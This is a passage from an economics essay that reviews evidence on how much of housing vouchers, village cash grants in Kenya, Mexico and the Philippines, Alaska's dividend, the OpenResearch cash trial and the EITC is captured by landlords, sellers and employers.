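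There are several reasons to trust this study more than Susin's. Places that had accumulated many vouchers by 1993 may have had fast-rising rents for other reasons. Eriksen and Ross found that northeastern areas had more vouchers than otherwise similar areas in 1999, but nothing they tested predicted which areas would gain most from the later expansion. The expansion also did not predict earlier rent growth. Susin compared neighborhoods rather than individual homes, and the quality of housing in the poorest third of neighborhoods changed a good deal between 1974 and 1993. The difference in time span doesn't explain why Susin's estimate was larger. Builders had 19 years to respond in Susin's study and only a year or two in the later one, which should have made Susin's estimate smaller.

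But "no overall rise" is weaker evidence against capture than it sounds, because so few tenants hold vouchers that even a small rise in rents could absorb much of the subsidy. Suppose 3% of tenants hold vouchers, roughly the level in Chicago in the late 1990s. A 10% expansion then gives vouchers to three more tenants in every 1,000, who receive a total of $1,320 a month at a typical subsidy of about $440 each in 2010 dollars. About 520 of every 1,000 homes in the study were cheap enough for voucher holders, and rents for these homes rose by an estimated 80 cents a month. That comes to $416, or just over 30% of the new subsidy. At the upper end of the margin of error, a rise of $2.81, the share would be 110%, while the lower end is a fall in rents. The study therefore casts doubt on Susin's figure but doesn't show that landlords' share is small.

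By the same arithmetic, the estimate for areas with inelastic housing supply looks too high. A rise of $18 a month on every flat near the ceiling would give landlords several dollars for each new dollar of subsidy. Rents probably did rise more in these areas, as theory predicts, but by less than the estimate.

An experiment in the 1970s came closer to testing cash for everyone. The government offered housing allowances to all eligible low-income households in and around Green Bay, Wisconsin, and South Bend, Indiana. The amount did not depend on what a household spent on housing, though its home had to meet minimum standards. Researchers found no significant difference in overall rents between these places and similar cities without the program. That fits the income elasticity of 0.19 for renters mentioned earlier, which came from a housing allowance experiment in the same two states. Eriksen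 and Ross caution that results from two mid-sized Midwestern cities may be a poor guide to today's average housing market.

### Raising the ceiling

The studies discussed so far concern the number of vouchers. In *How Do Changes in Housing Voucher Design Affect Rent and Neighborhood Quality?*, Collinson and Ganong (2018) studied what happens when existing vouchers become more generous.

In 2005, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) used data from the 2000 census to update its Fair Market Rents, which are used to set the ceiling on voucher rents. The update corrected errors that had built up over a decade, raising the figure for a two-bedroom home by 22% in Rhode Island and lowering it by 11% in Greater Boston. By 2010, each extra dollar on the ceiling had raised voucher rents by 46 cents but the measured quality of homes and neighborhoods by only 5 cents. Tenants did not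 move to areas with less poverty.

Those records contained little about the condition of the homes, so Collinson and Ganong also studied an increase in 39 metropolitan areas in 2001. They had a survey of more than 300,000 voucher holders from that period, with questions about broken heating, mold and cockroaches. For each dollar of the increase, rents rose by 47 cents and quality by 4 cents, although the quality estimate is imprecise.

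The government spends an extra dollar only if the rent rises by a dollar, so landlords' share is measured against the 46 cents it did spend. About 41 of those cents bought no measurable improvement in housing, which means landlords captured nearly 90% of the additional money. That estimate may be too high, because when Collinson and Ganong followed the same addresses over time, rents rose by only 15 cents for each dollar added to the ceiling. If that were the true price effect for all voucher homes, and better housing explained the rest of the 46 cents, landlords' share would be about a third. Collinson and Ganong suggest instead that rents rose less at the same addresses because housing authorities find it easier to resist an increase when they know what the same flat cost before. Olsen objects that the 2001 study covered a short period and mostly tenants who had not moved, and that a slightly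 higher ceiling gave them little reason to look for a new home.

In 2011, after a court settlement, HUD replaced the Dallas area's single voucher ceiling with a separate one for each ZIP code, which raised ceilings by up to 30% in expensive neighborhoods and cut them by up to 20% in cheap ones. Landlords again adjusted their rents, by 57 cents for each dollar of change in the ceiling. But tenants could now use their vouchers in neighborhoods that had been too expensive. Compared with tenants in nearby Fort Worth, which kept a single ceiling, Dallas tenants who moved went to neighborhoods that were 0.23 standard deviations better on an index of crime, poverty, unemployment, school results and single parenthood. Violent crime improved the most. Some families also received counseling about where to move, which could account for about a fifth of the effect.

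Setting voucher ceilings by ZIP code cost the government nothing on balance over the first few years, because lower payments in cheap neighborhoods offset the cost of moves to better ones. Raising the ceiling everywhere mostly lets landlords charge more for the flats tenants already occupy. Under ZIP-code ceilings, a tenant has to move to a more expensive area to get the larger subsidy.

### Overcharging in Milwaukee

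A single voucher rent ceiling for a whole metropolitan area is well above market rents in its poorest neighborhoods, so overcharging should be worst there. Desmond and Perkins tested this with a survey of Milwaukee tenants from 2009 to 2011. Landlords charged voucher holders $51 to $68 a month more than other tenants in comparable homes and neighborhoods. The difference was $77 to $83 in disadvantaged neighborhoods and not significant in better ones. They estimated that overcharging cost taxpayers $3.8 million a year in Milwaukee, enough to help another 620 families.

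The local housing authority paid an average of $558 a month per voucher in 2010, so the overcharge was roughly a tenth of the subsidy. Landlords could still capture most of each *extra* dollar when the ceiling rises, because most of a voucher pays the ordinary rent on the flat. Like the Finnish comparisons, this comparison would not detect a rise in all rents.

Olsen, writing in HUD's journal *Cityscape*, argues that even a tenth is too high. The sample included only 57 voucher holders. It probably included about 100 households in subsidized housing projects that Desmond and Perkins counted as unassisted. These households paid less than market rent, which would make voucher rents look high by comparison.

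Olsen also objects on theoretical grounds that a tenant who pays $300 for any flat under the ceiling has no reason to resist a high rent but every reason to look for the best flat. If she finds an unusually good one for $1,090, the government gets a bargain. Olsen therefore expects the program to overpay for the worst flats and underpay for the best. Three national studies found rents 4 to 5% above market levels in 1979, 4% below in the mid-1980s and 10% below in 2000, which is broadly consistent with modest differences overall. Most of this evidence comes from an earlier version of the program that did not let tenants rent above the ceiling, and Olsen expects more overpayment under current rules. The pattern of overpayment by neighborhood is better established than the average across the program.

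### ZIP-code ceilings beyond Dallas

HUD required 24 metropolitan areas to set voucher ceilings by ZIP code by 2018, and 41 more starting in 2025. In a November 2025 draft, Park compares housing authorities in the two groups. By 2023, federal spending per voucher was 4.7%, or $57 a month, lower under the ZIP-code ceilings.

Tenants bore part of that, paying $29 a month more. Only about $13 of the increase was the usual share of their higher incomes. The other $16 or so came from tenants in cheap neighborhoods whose rents now exceeded the lower ceilings. Park argues that the reform also reduced overcharging, since the gap between ceilings and median rents narrowed by about five percentage points in the cheapest neighborhoods. This is indirect evidence at best, because HUD sets the ceilings and the gap does not show what landlords actually charged voucher holders.

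Market rents rose by 2 to 3% in expensive neighborhoods, including for tenants without vouchers, but did not change noticeably in cheap ones. In a 2024 study of Dallas, however, Park found that rents in cheap neighborhoods fell. This is probably because Dallas did not protect existing tenants from the lower voucher ceilings, so many had to move quickly and demand for cheap apartments dropped. The savings in Dallas did not last. Federal spending rose substantially in later years as the share of voucher households in expensive neighborhoods grew from 29% in 2017 to 43% in 2022.

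### Giving the money to tenants

Some cities are trying direct rental assistance, which gives tenants housing money as cash. *Direct Rental Assistance and Landlords* (Garboden, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can restore tenants' reason to bargain, provided they keep whatever they save by renting a cheaper flat. Some proposals would instead pay tenants the difference between their rent and 30% of their income. Tenants would then gain nothing from a lower rent, just as with a voucher, and Garboden and colleagues warn that rents would probably be inflated.

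Between 2011 and 2020, researchers interviewed 157 landlords and property managers in Baltimore, Washington, Cleveland and Dallas about vouchers, so their conclusions about cash are predictions. Landlords valued vouchers because the government's part of the rent arrives every month. They disliked the inspections and paperwork, which cash could avoid, but many doubted that tenants would put rent first if they received the money themselves.

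Landlords also commonly require a tenant's income to be two or three times the rent. A tenant with $1,200 a month in wages and a $1,200 voucher could qualify for a flat costing $1,600. If she received the $1,200 in cash instead, she would qualify for only $800 to $1,200, or $400 to $600 if she had no wages. The rule makes cash less useful for renting, but it also restrains rents, because each extra dollar of income raises the rent a new tenant can qualify for by only 33 to 50 cents. Landlords could relax the rule if vacant flats became hard to fill.

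The largest body of results so far comes from Philadelphia. The city's PHLHousing+ program began making monthly payments to 301 low-income families with children in the fall of 2022 and was scheduled to end in June 2026, according to the Stoneleigh Foundation's *PHLHousing+ Housing Security Outcomes After Two Years* (2025). NLIHC's *Study Compares Direct-to-Tenant Cash Assistance and Housing Vouchers in Philadelphia* (2025) reports that all of the families offered cash were able to use it, about three months sooner on average than families offered vouchers, of whom 75% were able to use them. Researchers told Penn Today that forced moves and homelessness fell substantially.

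A family that receives cash instead of a voucher can rent from landlords who are unwilling to join a government program, so it has more apartments to choose from and less reason to accept an inflated rent from a landlord who specializes in vouchers. The Philadelphia results are consistent with this explanation, but 301 families are too few to affect rents in a large city, so the program cannot show what landlords would charge if all their tenants received cash.

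## Cash grants to whole villages in Kenya, Mexico and the Philippines

To see how cash affects prices, researchers need to give it to a large share of the people in a local market, which costs much less in a poor rural area than in Philadelphia. In western Kenya, $1,000 covers about nine months of a poor household's spending. A charity there gave hundreds of villages roughly $10.5 million, equal to more than a tenth of their economy.

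### Why the lottery has to be between places

Like the Finnish rent studies, a trial that pays only some households in a village, chosen by lottery, cannot detect a price increase that every household faces. It also overstates the grant's benefit, because the higher prices make the households without grants poorer.

Choosing villages by lottery avoids this problem if people shop only in their own village. If a market serves both villages that received grants and villages that didn't, its prices rise for both, and comparing them again misses part of the effect. Researchers therefore need some areas that receive a lot of money and others that receive little.

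Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, randomized cash grants across 653 villages in Siaya County, Kenya. One lottery decided whether one third or two thirds of each group of neighboring villages would get grants, and a second picked the villages. GiveDirectly, a charity that one of the researchers co-founded, then paid the chosen villages in random order. The amount of new cash near a market therefore varied by chance, between places and from month to month. The researchers recorded the prices of 70 products every month in 61 markets for at least two years, and tested whether a market's prices rose when more cash arrived nearby.

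### Kenya: a large sum and almost no inflation

GiveDirectly paid $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households that it classed as poor because they had thatched roofs. About a third of households qualified. Each household received the money in three installments over eight months, and payments in the peak year equaled about 16% of the recipient villages' annual output. Adjusted for Kenya's lower prices, each grant was worth $1,871, and the other amounts from this trial are adjusted the same way.

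Consumer prices rose by 0.1% on average, and by 0.22% at the upper end of the margin of error. Even in the month when the most cash reached a market, the estimated rise was 0.4%.

The grants averaged about $300 per household in the study area, counting households that got nothing. A typical household spent $2,536 a year, so prices that were 0.1% higher for the 31 months of the program cost it about $6.50. As a rough estimate, sellers therefore captured about 2 cents of each dollar, or 5 cents at the upper end.

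Households that received no grant gained too. Eighteen months after the payments began, they were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have, about the same increase as among recipients. They had not run down their savings, borrowed more or received significantly more in gifts. Their yearly income had risen by $225, of which $183 came from wages. Most of these gains went to households that were too well off to qualify for a grant.

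Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar of grants raised local output by about $2.50 over 29 months, after adjusting for inflation. This multiplier is much less certain than the price results. Its standard error is 1.4, so the true value could plausibly be below 1 or above 4.

Business revenue rose by 65% in paid villages and 48% in unpaid ones. At the final survey, yearly profits were $56 per household higher in paid villages and $35 higher in unpaid ones, but neither increase was statistically distinguishable from zero, and profits had fallen as a share of sales. Profits rose strongly early on and account for about two thirds of the estimated rise in local income over the full 29 months, though this estimate is also imprecise. In most non-farm businesses in the area, the owner is the only worker, so "profit" includes pay for the owner's time. Shopkeepers who earned more were not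 capturing the transfers, because they did so mainly by serving more customers at nearly the same prices.

### Shops with time on their hands

The average non-farm business in the study had 1.9 customers an hour. A grain mill needs a building, a machine and someone to run it, however many people bring their maize. When neighbors have more to spend, the miller can grind more by buying only more fuel. The supply elasticity in the cash formula is therefore very high, which brings the capture share close to zero.

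Idle capacity would also explain why output grew so much even though villagers worked no more hours in total, used no more land and invested only slightly more in their businesses. Egger and colleagues call this explanation speculative because they did not measure how much spare capacity firms had.

Several of them later did so in rural and urban Kenya. In *Slack and Economic Development*, Walker, Shah and colleagues (2024) use "slack" to mean labor and capital that firms have but do not fully use. They trace much of it to inputs that come only in whole units, such as a mill. Firms use more of their capacity when they are larger, have better access to markets or operate where there is more economic activity. They therefore expect cash to have a meaningfully smaller multiplier in cities, where a busy business that gets more customers may have to hire, expand or raise its prices.

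Their model also suggests that trials like the Kenyan one miss some inflation, because prices may rise in the comparison villages too. The 2% capture share may therefore be too low. Egger and colleagues doubt that it is far off, because they detected price effects only in markets very close to where the cash was given out.

### Land, which nobody could bring in

Villagers could not create more land to meet higher demand. Because land sales are rare in Siaya, researchers in the same trial asked households what an acre like theirs would sell for. They estimated that the program raised the prices reported by recipients by 9% and those reported by other households by 14%, but neither estimate is statistically significant. They also found no significant change in land rents.

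Taken literally, the estimates would mean that the average household's land gained nearly $500 in value, although the grants averaged only $300 per household. This is hard to believe, because a one-time payment should add little to what the land earns in later years.

A second Kenyan trial found a clearer rise. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, studied 295 villages in Siaya and Bomet counties. GiveDirectly paid every adult, rich or poor, in 195 of them. Adults were to receive $0.75 a day for 12 years in 44 villages, the same daily amount for two years in 80, and about $500 at once in 71. The other 100 villages received nothing and served as the comparison group. After almost two years, adults in all three paid groups had received similar totals, equal to 11 or 12% of household spending in the comparison villages over the same period.

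Banerjee and colleagues detected no change in consumer prices, but their data could not rule out a meaningful one because they collected detailed prices only once and the amount of cash varied less between markets than in the earlier trial. In the villages with 12-year payments, the number of non-farm businesses grew by 25%, and nearly all of the extra non-farm revenue came from shops. Wages also rose, which increased costs for employers.

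Households' estimates of their land's value rose by about 15 to 20%, a gain larger than all the cash they had received. New buildings and repairs explain only a small part of this. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the villages had become more attractive places to live, and new residents did move in. They also suggest that people wanted to put their savings into land, which pushed up its price because its supply is fixed.

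Land values rose in all three groups, including villages where the payments had ended or were about to end, so the increase cannot be mainly due to future payments being priced into land. The values are also owners' estimates, in a place where only about 2% of households buy land in a year. Owners who feel richer may name a higher price.

If the increase is real, most of it went to the recipients, since the average household owned 1.7 acres. It hurts people who still need to buy land, such as newcomers and young adults setting up a home. In a city where most recipients rent, a similar increase would mostly benefit people who don't receive the transfers.

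### Mexico: cash or a box of food

Between 2003 and 2005, the Mexican government tested two kinds of aid in 208 poor villages in the south. Poor households received 150 pesos a month in cash, about $15, in a quarter of the villages, and a monthly box of packaged food, including rice, beans, pasta and cooking oil, in half of them. The rest got nothing. Nearly nine in ten households qualified, and the cash added 7% to total village income.

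The food would have cost 206 pesos in local shops, but Cunha and colleagues estimate that it was worth only 146 pesos to households because it included things they would not have bought themselves. The boxes and the cash therefore made people richer by about the same amount, but the boxes also added to the village's food supply because the government trucked them in.

One to two years later, the foods in the box cost 3.7% less in villages that received boxes than in villages without aid. In the cash villages they cost 0.2% more, and other foods cost 0.9% more. Neither increase was statistically distinguishable from zero.

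Families spent about 1,300 pesos a month on food, many times the value of the transfer, so even these small price increases would cost each household about 10 pesos a month. Sellers would then capture roughly 8% of the cash, but the margin of error runs from a fall in prices to a capture share above 40%. The trial is therefore good evidence that food boxes lead to lower prices than cash, but weak evidence that sellers capture little of a cash payment.

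Most of the difference came from remote villages. In the half of the sample that was poorer, smaller and farther from towns, cash raised food prices by an estimated 1.5%. Assuming the same spending on food, the capture share is about 15%, again with a wide margin of error. In the other half, cash did not raise prices. Cunha and colleagues note that an earlier study of Oportunidades, a larger Mexican cash program in more developed villages, also found no price effects.

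Remote villages tend to have less outside trade and less competition between shops, and Cunha and colleagues tested whether each affected prices. Where local prices did not follow those in Mexico City, a sign of little trade between the two, the foods in the box cost 6.3% less in villages that received boxes than in those that received cash. Where local prices did follow the capital's, the difference was 0.6%. Competition had a separate effect, with a difference of 5.5% in villages where shops appeared to have market power and zero elsewhere. The researchers inferred market power from discounts on larger purchases, which shops in a competitive market would have less scope to offer.

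Weak competition also helps to explain why the price difference between cash and food boxes lasted. The difference was at least as large in villages where the program had been running longest. Shopkeepers told the researchers that they meet a sudden rise in demand by buying costly extra stock in a neighboring village, but can meet a permanent rise by changing their regular orders. If shops competed hard, prices should therefore have returned to normal within months.

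Some of the money that sellers captured may have gone back to recipients, since about three quarters of households grew crops or kept animals. Yearly farm profits were 186 pesos higher in cash villages than in villages without aid. But the data on farm profits are poor, and higher prices are only one possible cause, since cash also helps farmers invest.

### The Philippines: dearer food for families without the cash

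In 2009, the Philippine government began Pantawid, a national program of cash payments to poor households. Filmer, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children*, found that the program raised the prices of perishable foods in some markets. It also increased stunting, meaning being too short for one's age, among young children in households that received nothing. The share of these children who were stunted rose by 11 percentage points, or 34%, which implies an increase from about 32% to 43%.

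An earlier version, *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Nonbeneficiary Children* (2018), reports that the program added 9% to village income. Prices of perishable, protein-rich foods rose (Egger and colleagues cite 5 to 7%), while other food prices did not change. A World Bank presentation on the study points to transport costs and to how easily traders can move a food between markets.

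An 11-point rise in stunting is surprisingly large for a price increase of this size. But both prices and stunting rose more where the program paid a larger share of households, which supports the view that higher prices caused the rise in stunting. The effects were also larger in remote villages, and they persisted two and a half years after the program began.

In Kenya, by contrast, households without grants were no worse off on measures of food security and health. Food prices barely changed, and wages rose. Families outside the Philippine program faced higher food prices without a payment to help cover them. A universal payment would have reached them too, though they would still have lost part of it to higher prices.

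### Where prices rose

In all three countries, cash raised prices mainly where traders could not easily bring in more goods. Prices rose mainly in remote villages in Mexico and for food that spoils in the Philippines. The pattern was the same in Kenya, but the increases were much smaller. Prices there rose by an average of 0.17% in poorly connected markets and 0.07% in well-connected ones. In the most isolated markets, prices of goods that are hard to transport rose by 0.2 to 0.3%.

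In Kenya, the prices of perishable foods also barely rose, so perishability alone does not explain the Philippine result. Siaya may have been unusually easy to supply, because it is densely populated, a highway from the port of Mombasa runs through it, and the average village has two markets within four kilometers. The Kenyan grants were also one-time payments, whereas the Philippine program was still raising prices after two and a half years. Egger and colleagues do not resolve the difference between the two studies.

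The Kenyan grants also came from donors outside the area, so they added more to local demand than a payment funded by local taxes would have.

### Why cheap village homes say little about city rents

Poor households in Siaya that want better homes usually buy building materials rather than rent. By the end of the study, the grants had raised the value of recipients' homes by $477, or 79%, measured by the cost of building a similar home. Timber, cement and iron sheets arrive by road, and prices of durable goods rose by only about 0.2%, so villagers could spend their cash on housing with almost no effect on its cost.

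A tenant in a large American city cannot do this, because the supply of floor space there grows little when rents rise. The near-absence of inflation in Siaya's markets is therefore weak evidence of how the same payment would affect her rent. Land is the closest thing in these trials to housing in such a city. In both Kenyan trials, its estimated value rose far more than consumer prices did, although those estimates are based on what owners believed their land would sell for.

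## Alaska's yearly dividend and the OpenResearch cash trial

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly cash dividend since 1982 from a state fund built on oil income. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2023), in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes*, call it the largest continuous payment of its kind in the world. It is the closest existing match to a universal payment from a windfall, and unlike the village grants, it goes to people who face American housing costs. But it is much smaller than most proposed basic incomes.

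### How the fund pays out

When large-scale oil production began in the 1970s, Alaska's legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million. Voters then created the Permanent Fund in 1976 to invest part of the state's oil royalties. The fund was worth $91.9 billion by 2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Adults and children receive equal dividends once they have lived in Alaska for a year, with a few exceptions, such as people in prison for a felony.

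For decades the dividend followed a formula based on the fund's average earnings over five years. Alaska Business reports that Governor Bill Walker broke with the formula in 2016 by vetoing part of the payment, and that in 2018 the legislature voted to let the state draw up to 5% of the fund's value each year for its own expenses. Legislators now set the dividend in budget negotiations, weighing it against other state spending.

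In October 2026 Alaska began paying $1,200 each to more than 600,000 people. Sabbatini (2026), in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, attributes $200 of this to unexpectedly high oil revenue during the Iran war. The other $1,000 matched the 2025 dividend, which was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation. An earlier version of the budget would have paid $1,500 and cost $992 million instead of $674 million, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division. Homebuyers in Anchorage therefore can't count on any particular dividend, which should limit how much of it gets built into property prices.

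Bibler and colleagues report that the dividend was usually 2 to 6% of Alaskans' personal income from 1994 to 2017. They put the state's economy at $55 billion, and the 2026 payments add up to roughly $800 million, or about 1.5% of that. A family of four gets $4,800, or $400 a month.

### Jobs in Alaska after 1982

If recipients' spending leads local businesses to hire, some of the extra demand raises output and less of it raises prices. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, estimated how the dividend affected employment. Nearly every Alaskan receives it, so they had no comparison group within the state. They instead used the synthetic control method, which compares Alaska with a weighted average of other states. The weights are chosen so that this average resembles Alaska as closely as possible before 1982 in employment, age,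 education and mix of industries. The difference in employment between the two afterwards is the estimated effect of the dividend. To see whether chance could produce such a difference, they repeated the exercise, pretending that a dividend had started in other states or other years.

A study of Alaska's yearly dividend found no change in the share of people with jobs, while the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Evidence from lottery winners suggests the money alone should have lowered employment by 1.7 points, because some people can afford to stop working. Evidence on local spending suggests the extra demand should have raised it by 1.0 point. The study's estimate was a rise of 0.1 points, so the demand effect may have been somewhat larger than expected.

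The pattern across industries fits this explanation. Employment appeared to fall in businesses that sell mainly outside Alaska but hardly changed in those that serve local customers. Jones and Marinescu call this evidence suggestive. Local spending may have saved jobs in shops and restaurants that would otherwise have been lost, but the evidence does not show a hiring boom there.

Bibler and colleagues point out that two other events make the long-run comparison less reliable. Workers finished the Trans-Alaska Pipeline five years before the first dividend, and the state abolished its income tax in 1980. Bibler and colleagues instead tested whether employment changed more in the months after each payment in years with a larger dividend. An extra $1,000 per person raised men's employment by 1.7 percentage points in those months and reduced employed women's work by 1.25 hours a week. Over a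 full year, the two effects together reduced total work by 0.8%.

### Poverty and spending

*A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024) estimates that the dividend has reduced the number of Alaskans below the US poverty line by 20 to 40%. Among rural Indigenous Alaskans, the dividend has cut the poverty rate from 28% to less than 22%. The effect has weakened since 2000 as inflation has eroded the dividend's value. These figures compare people's incomes with and without the dividend, so they would be the same even if landlords had taken part of the money through higher rents.

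*What do we know about the effects of the Alaska Permanent Fund* (Guettabi, 2019) describes two studies of how households spend the dividend, with conflicting results. The older one found that households did not change their spending when the dividend arrived. The newer one used detailed transaction records from a personal finance website and found that people spent 22 to 24 cents of each dollar on services and goods such as food and fuel within three months. The richest fifth of households spent about 70 cents of each dollar and the poorest fifth about 10. A yearly payment that is partly spent soon after it arrives in autumn may raise rents less than a monthly one, though neither study tested this.

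### Little evidence on prices, and almost none on rents

*Universal Cash Transfers and Inflation*, a second paper by Jones and Marinescu (2022), applied the synthetic control method to Alaskan prices. Its best substitute for Alaska was a weighted average of Minnesota (56%), Maryland (35%) and Colorado (9%). Inflation in this average had not followed Alaska's before 1982, and the match was worse than 97% of those in the trial runs for other states and years.

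From 1982 to 2015, inflation was 0.2 percentage points a year higher in Alaska than in its substitute. The difference is not statistically significant, but an extra 0.2 points a year would leave prices about 7% higher after 34 years. Dividends are worth about 7.25% of labor income in Alaska, so price increases on that scale would cancel most or all of their value. The margin of error runs from 0.5 points a year below the substitute to 1 point above it, so the data are consistent with both no capture and total capture.

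The same paper compares price levels in the first five years. With 1981 prices set at 100, Alaska's were on average 4.5 points higher than the substitute's, a statistically significant difference. That would have cost someone spending $10,000 a year about $400, when the average dividend was about $540. But the estimated increase was larger for nationally traded goods than for local services. Extra demand in a small state should raise the price of local services more, so the gap probably has more to do with the poor match than with the dividend. The repeal of the income tax had also left Alaskans with more to spend. *The Price Effects of Universal Basic Income* (Broshy, 2020), an undergraduate thesis, found no meaningful difference between consumer prices in Anchorage and in a similar mixture of other cities.

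No published study appears to estimate the dividend's effect on Alaskan rents or house prices. The ten papers in Guettabi's survey cover work, health, spending, poverty, inequality and crime, but not housing. The Alaska Department of Labor has attributed recent rent increases to higher costs, wages and incomes and to fewer vacancies, but it has not estimated the effect of dividends separately.

Even a careful study might not detect an effect on rent. If landlords took 17.5% of the payment, as in the worked example for cash, a couple receiving $2,400 a year would pay $35 more a month in rent. Oil booms and busts could easily hide a change of that size.

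### A payment that people can move to

In the worked example, the number of tenants stays the same, but people can qualify for Alaska's dividend by moving there. Newcomers need housing, and their demand adds to that of existing residents, who have more to spend.

The cash formula can be extended to include this. As before, let the payment be worth m percent of income, let rents rise by p percent and let tenants spend a share h of their income on rent. Residents are then better off by m − h × p percent of income. Write M for the percentage by which the population grows for each 1% of income that residents gain relative to people elsewhere. If newcomers rent as much housing as everyone else, the market balances when

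S × p = Y × m − D × p + M × (m − h × p)

and the capture share becomes

h × (Y + M) / (S + D + h × M)

With the earlier values (a rent share of 0.3 and income and demand elasticities of 0.7), landlords capture these shares of the payment:

| Population response, M | Fixed housing supply | Supply elasticity 0.5 | Supply elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody moves) | 30% | 17.5% | 8% |
| 1 | 51% | 34% | 17% |
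| 3 | 69% | 53% | 31% |
| 10 | 87% | 76% | 56% |

The values of M are illustrative. As M grows without limit, the capture share approaches 100% even if builders can respond. When nobody moves, landlords have to stop raising rents once tenants begin to give up space. Newcomers take that space if people can move freely, so rents keep rising until living in Alaska with the dividend is no better than living elsewhere without it. Landowners then collect most of the lasting gain, and established tenants may be little better off.

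For Alaska, M is probably small. Newcomers must wait a year to qualify, and moving there is expensive. Jones and Marinescu estimate that the average family receives about $3,900 a year in dividends, or $119,000 in present value over a lifetime. That is a sizable reason to move, but only for people who expect to stay for decades. Howell, in a 2022 report for the state's labor department, finds that Alaska gained about 300 people a year from migration between around 1990 and 2010, then lost an average of 4,500 a year. The dividend did not cause a large influx, although more people might have left without it.

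Guettabi found no empirical work on whether the dividend attracts people to Alaska. A later study, *A Spatial Panel Analysis of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend's Role*, found no conclusive link between the size of the dividend and moves between the state's boroughs from 2001 to 2023. But residents receive the same amount in every borough, so the dividend gives them little reason to move from one to another.

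A national payment is much closer to the top row of the table, because recipients keep it wherever in the country they live. Only people abroad could gain the payment by moving, and a government could limit this with a long residence requirement. Some cities might still gain tenants and others lose them, since people with more money can afford to move, but the payment would not draw everyone to the same place. If a state or city set up its own fund from AI profits, its landowners could capture a larger share than under a national scheme that paid the same amount per person.

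### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

OpenResearch, a research nonprofit, ran a trial from November 2020 to October 2023 that gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month to keep them involved in the study. The 19th (2024) reports that participants were aged 21 to 40, had average household incomes of about $30,000, and came from urban, suburban and rural counties in Texas and Illinois. Sam Altman and OpenAI, the AI company he runs, contributed more than $24 million.

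Recipients spent $52 a month more on rent than the comparison group, according to OpenResearch's *Housing Access and Retention*. They received $950 a month more than that group, so about 5.5% of the extra money went to rent. Recipients were also 4.2 percentage points more likely to pay for housing at all. Many participants had been living with friends or family to save money, and the cash let some of them move out.

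Those moves could account for most of the extra rent. If each person who began paying for housing spent $900 a month, average housing spending across all recipients would rise by $38. The other $14 would come from recipients who already had their own homes and spent more to get a better or larger one, or to avoid moving to a cheaper one. Cash can therefore increase the number of households looking for a home, as housing benefit does, even though people do not have to rent to receive it.

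The $52 measures demand for housing, not how much of the cash landlords captured. The trial paid too few people, across too many places, to affect local rents. Like other trials that pay only some of the people in a market, it could not have detected a rent increase that everyone faced. Recipients who paid more for housing usually got something in return, such as a home of their own.

The trial does supply one input to the cash formula, the share of a payment that initially goes toward housing. It suggests 5.5%, compared with 21% in the worked example. With a rent share of 0.3, that implies an income elasticity of about 0.18, almost the same as the 0.19 for renters from the housing allowance experiment in Wisconsin and Indiana. Landlords would therefore capture about as little of a universal payment as that experiment implied: 5% with a supply elasticity of 0.5 and 8% with fixed supply.

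A permanent payment may send more money toward housing than the trial did. Someone who knows the cash will stop after three years may hesitate to sign a lease she could not afford without it. The trial also began during the pandemic, when many people had put off moving. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, found that spending measured in surveys rose by at least $300 a month, well short of $950. Some of the gap may be spending that participants forgot to report, including on housing. Recipients also worked somewhat less, so their total income rose by less than $950.

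Landlords' income requirements may also have limited the increase in rent, and some landlords required a good credit score. One recipient listed her payments as income to qualify for a larger home, and another used hers to pay off debt and raise her credit score by more than 100 points. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) reports that the poorest recipients searched more actively for new homes but were not significantly more likely to move. If everyone received the cash, more tenants would meet these requirements at once and compete for the same flats.

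Recipients in the trial kept their payments if they moved. By the third year, 56% of them had moved to a new home, against 51% of the comparison group, but only 9% had moved to another state, against 8%.

### Could employers take the money instead?

Like landlords, employers could gain from a transfer. This would happen if it led people to accept lower wages, as the US earned income tax credit (EITC) probably does. The credit adds to the incomes of low-paid workers, mostly those with children. Because it gives nothing to people without earnings, it encourages people to take jobs, and wages fall when more people compete for the same work.

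In the simplest version of the model, employers' share of a wage subsidy is

labor supply elasticity / (labor supply elasticity + labor demand elasticity)

This is the rent subsidy formula with the roles reversed, since workers are the sellers and employers are the buyers. If both elasticities are 0.5, employers capture half of the subsidy.

Rothstein (2010), in *Is the EITC as Good as an NIT?*, used a more detailed version to compare the credit with a negative income tax (NIT), which pays most to people with no earnings and less as they earn more. An extra dollar of EITC raised after-tax incomes by $0.73, while an extra dollar of NIT raised them by $1.39. The earlier working paper, *Is the EITC Equivalent to an NIT?* (2009), shows who gains and loses from each dollar once changes in working time are taken into account:

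| Group | EITC | Negative income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Women with children | +$0.83 | +$1.32 |
| Women without children | −$0.18 | +$0.23 |
| Employers | +$0.36 | −$0.55 |

Women without children lose from the EITC because they compete with recipients for jobs but mostly do not qualify for the credit. The outcome is worst for single mothers, the credit's main target, with employers capturing 55 cents of each extra dollar paid to them. Under the negative income tax, low-paid women work less, so employers have to raise wages for everyone in those jobs.

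These figures come from a simulation that assumes particular elasticities and ignores the taxes needed to pay for either program. Watson (2020) later estimated that women's wages fall by 28 to 37 cents for every dollar of new EITC spending, a range that includes Rothstein's 36 cents.

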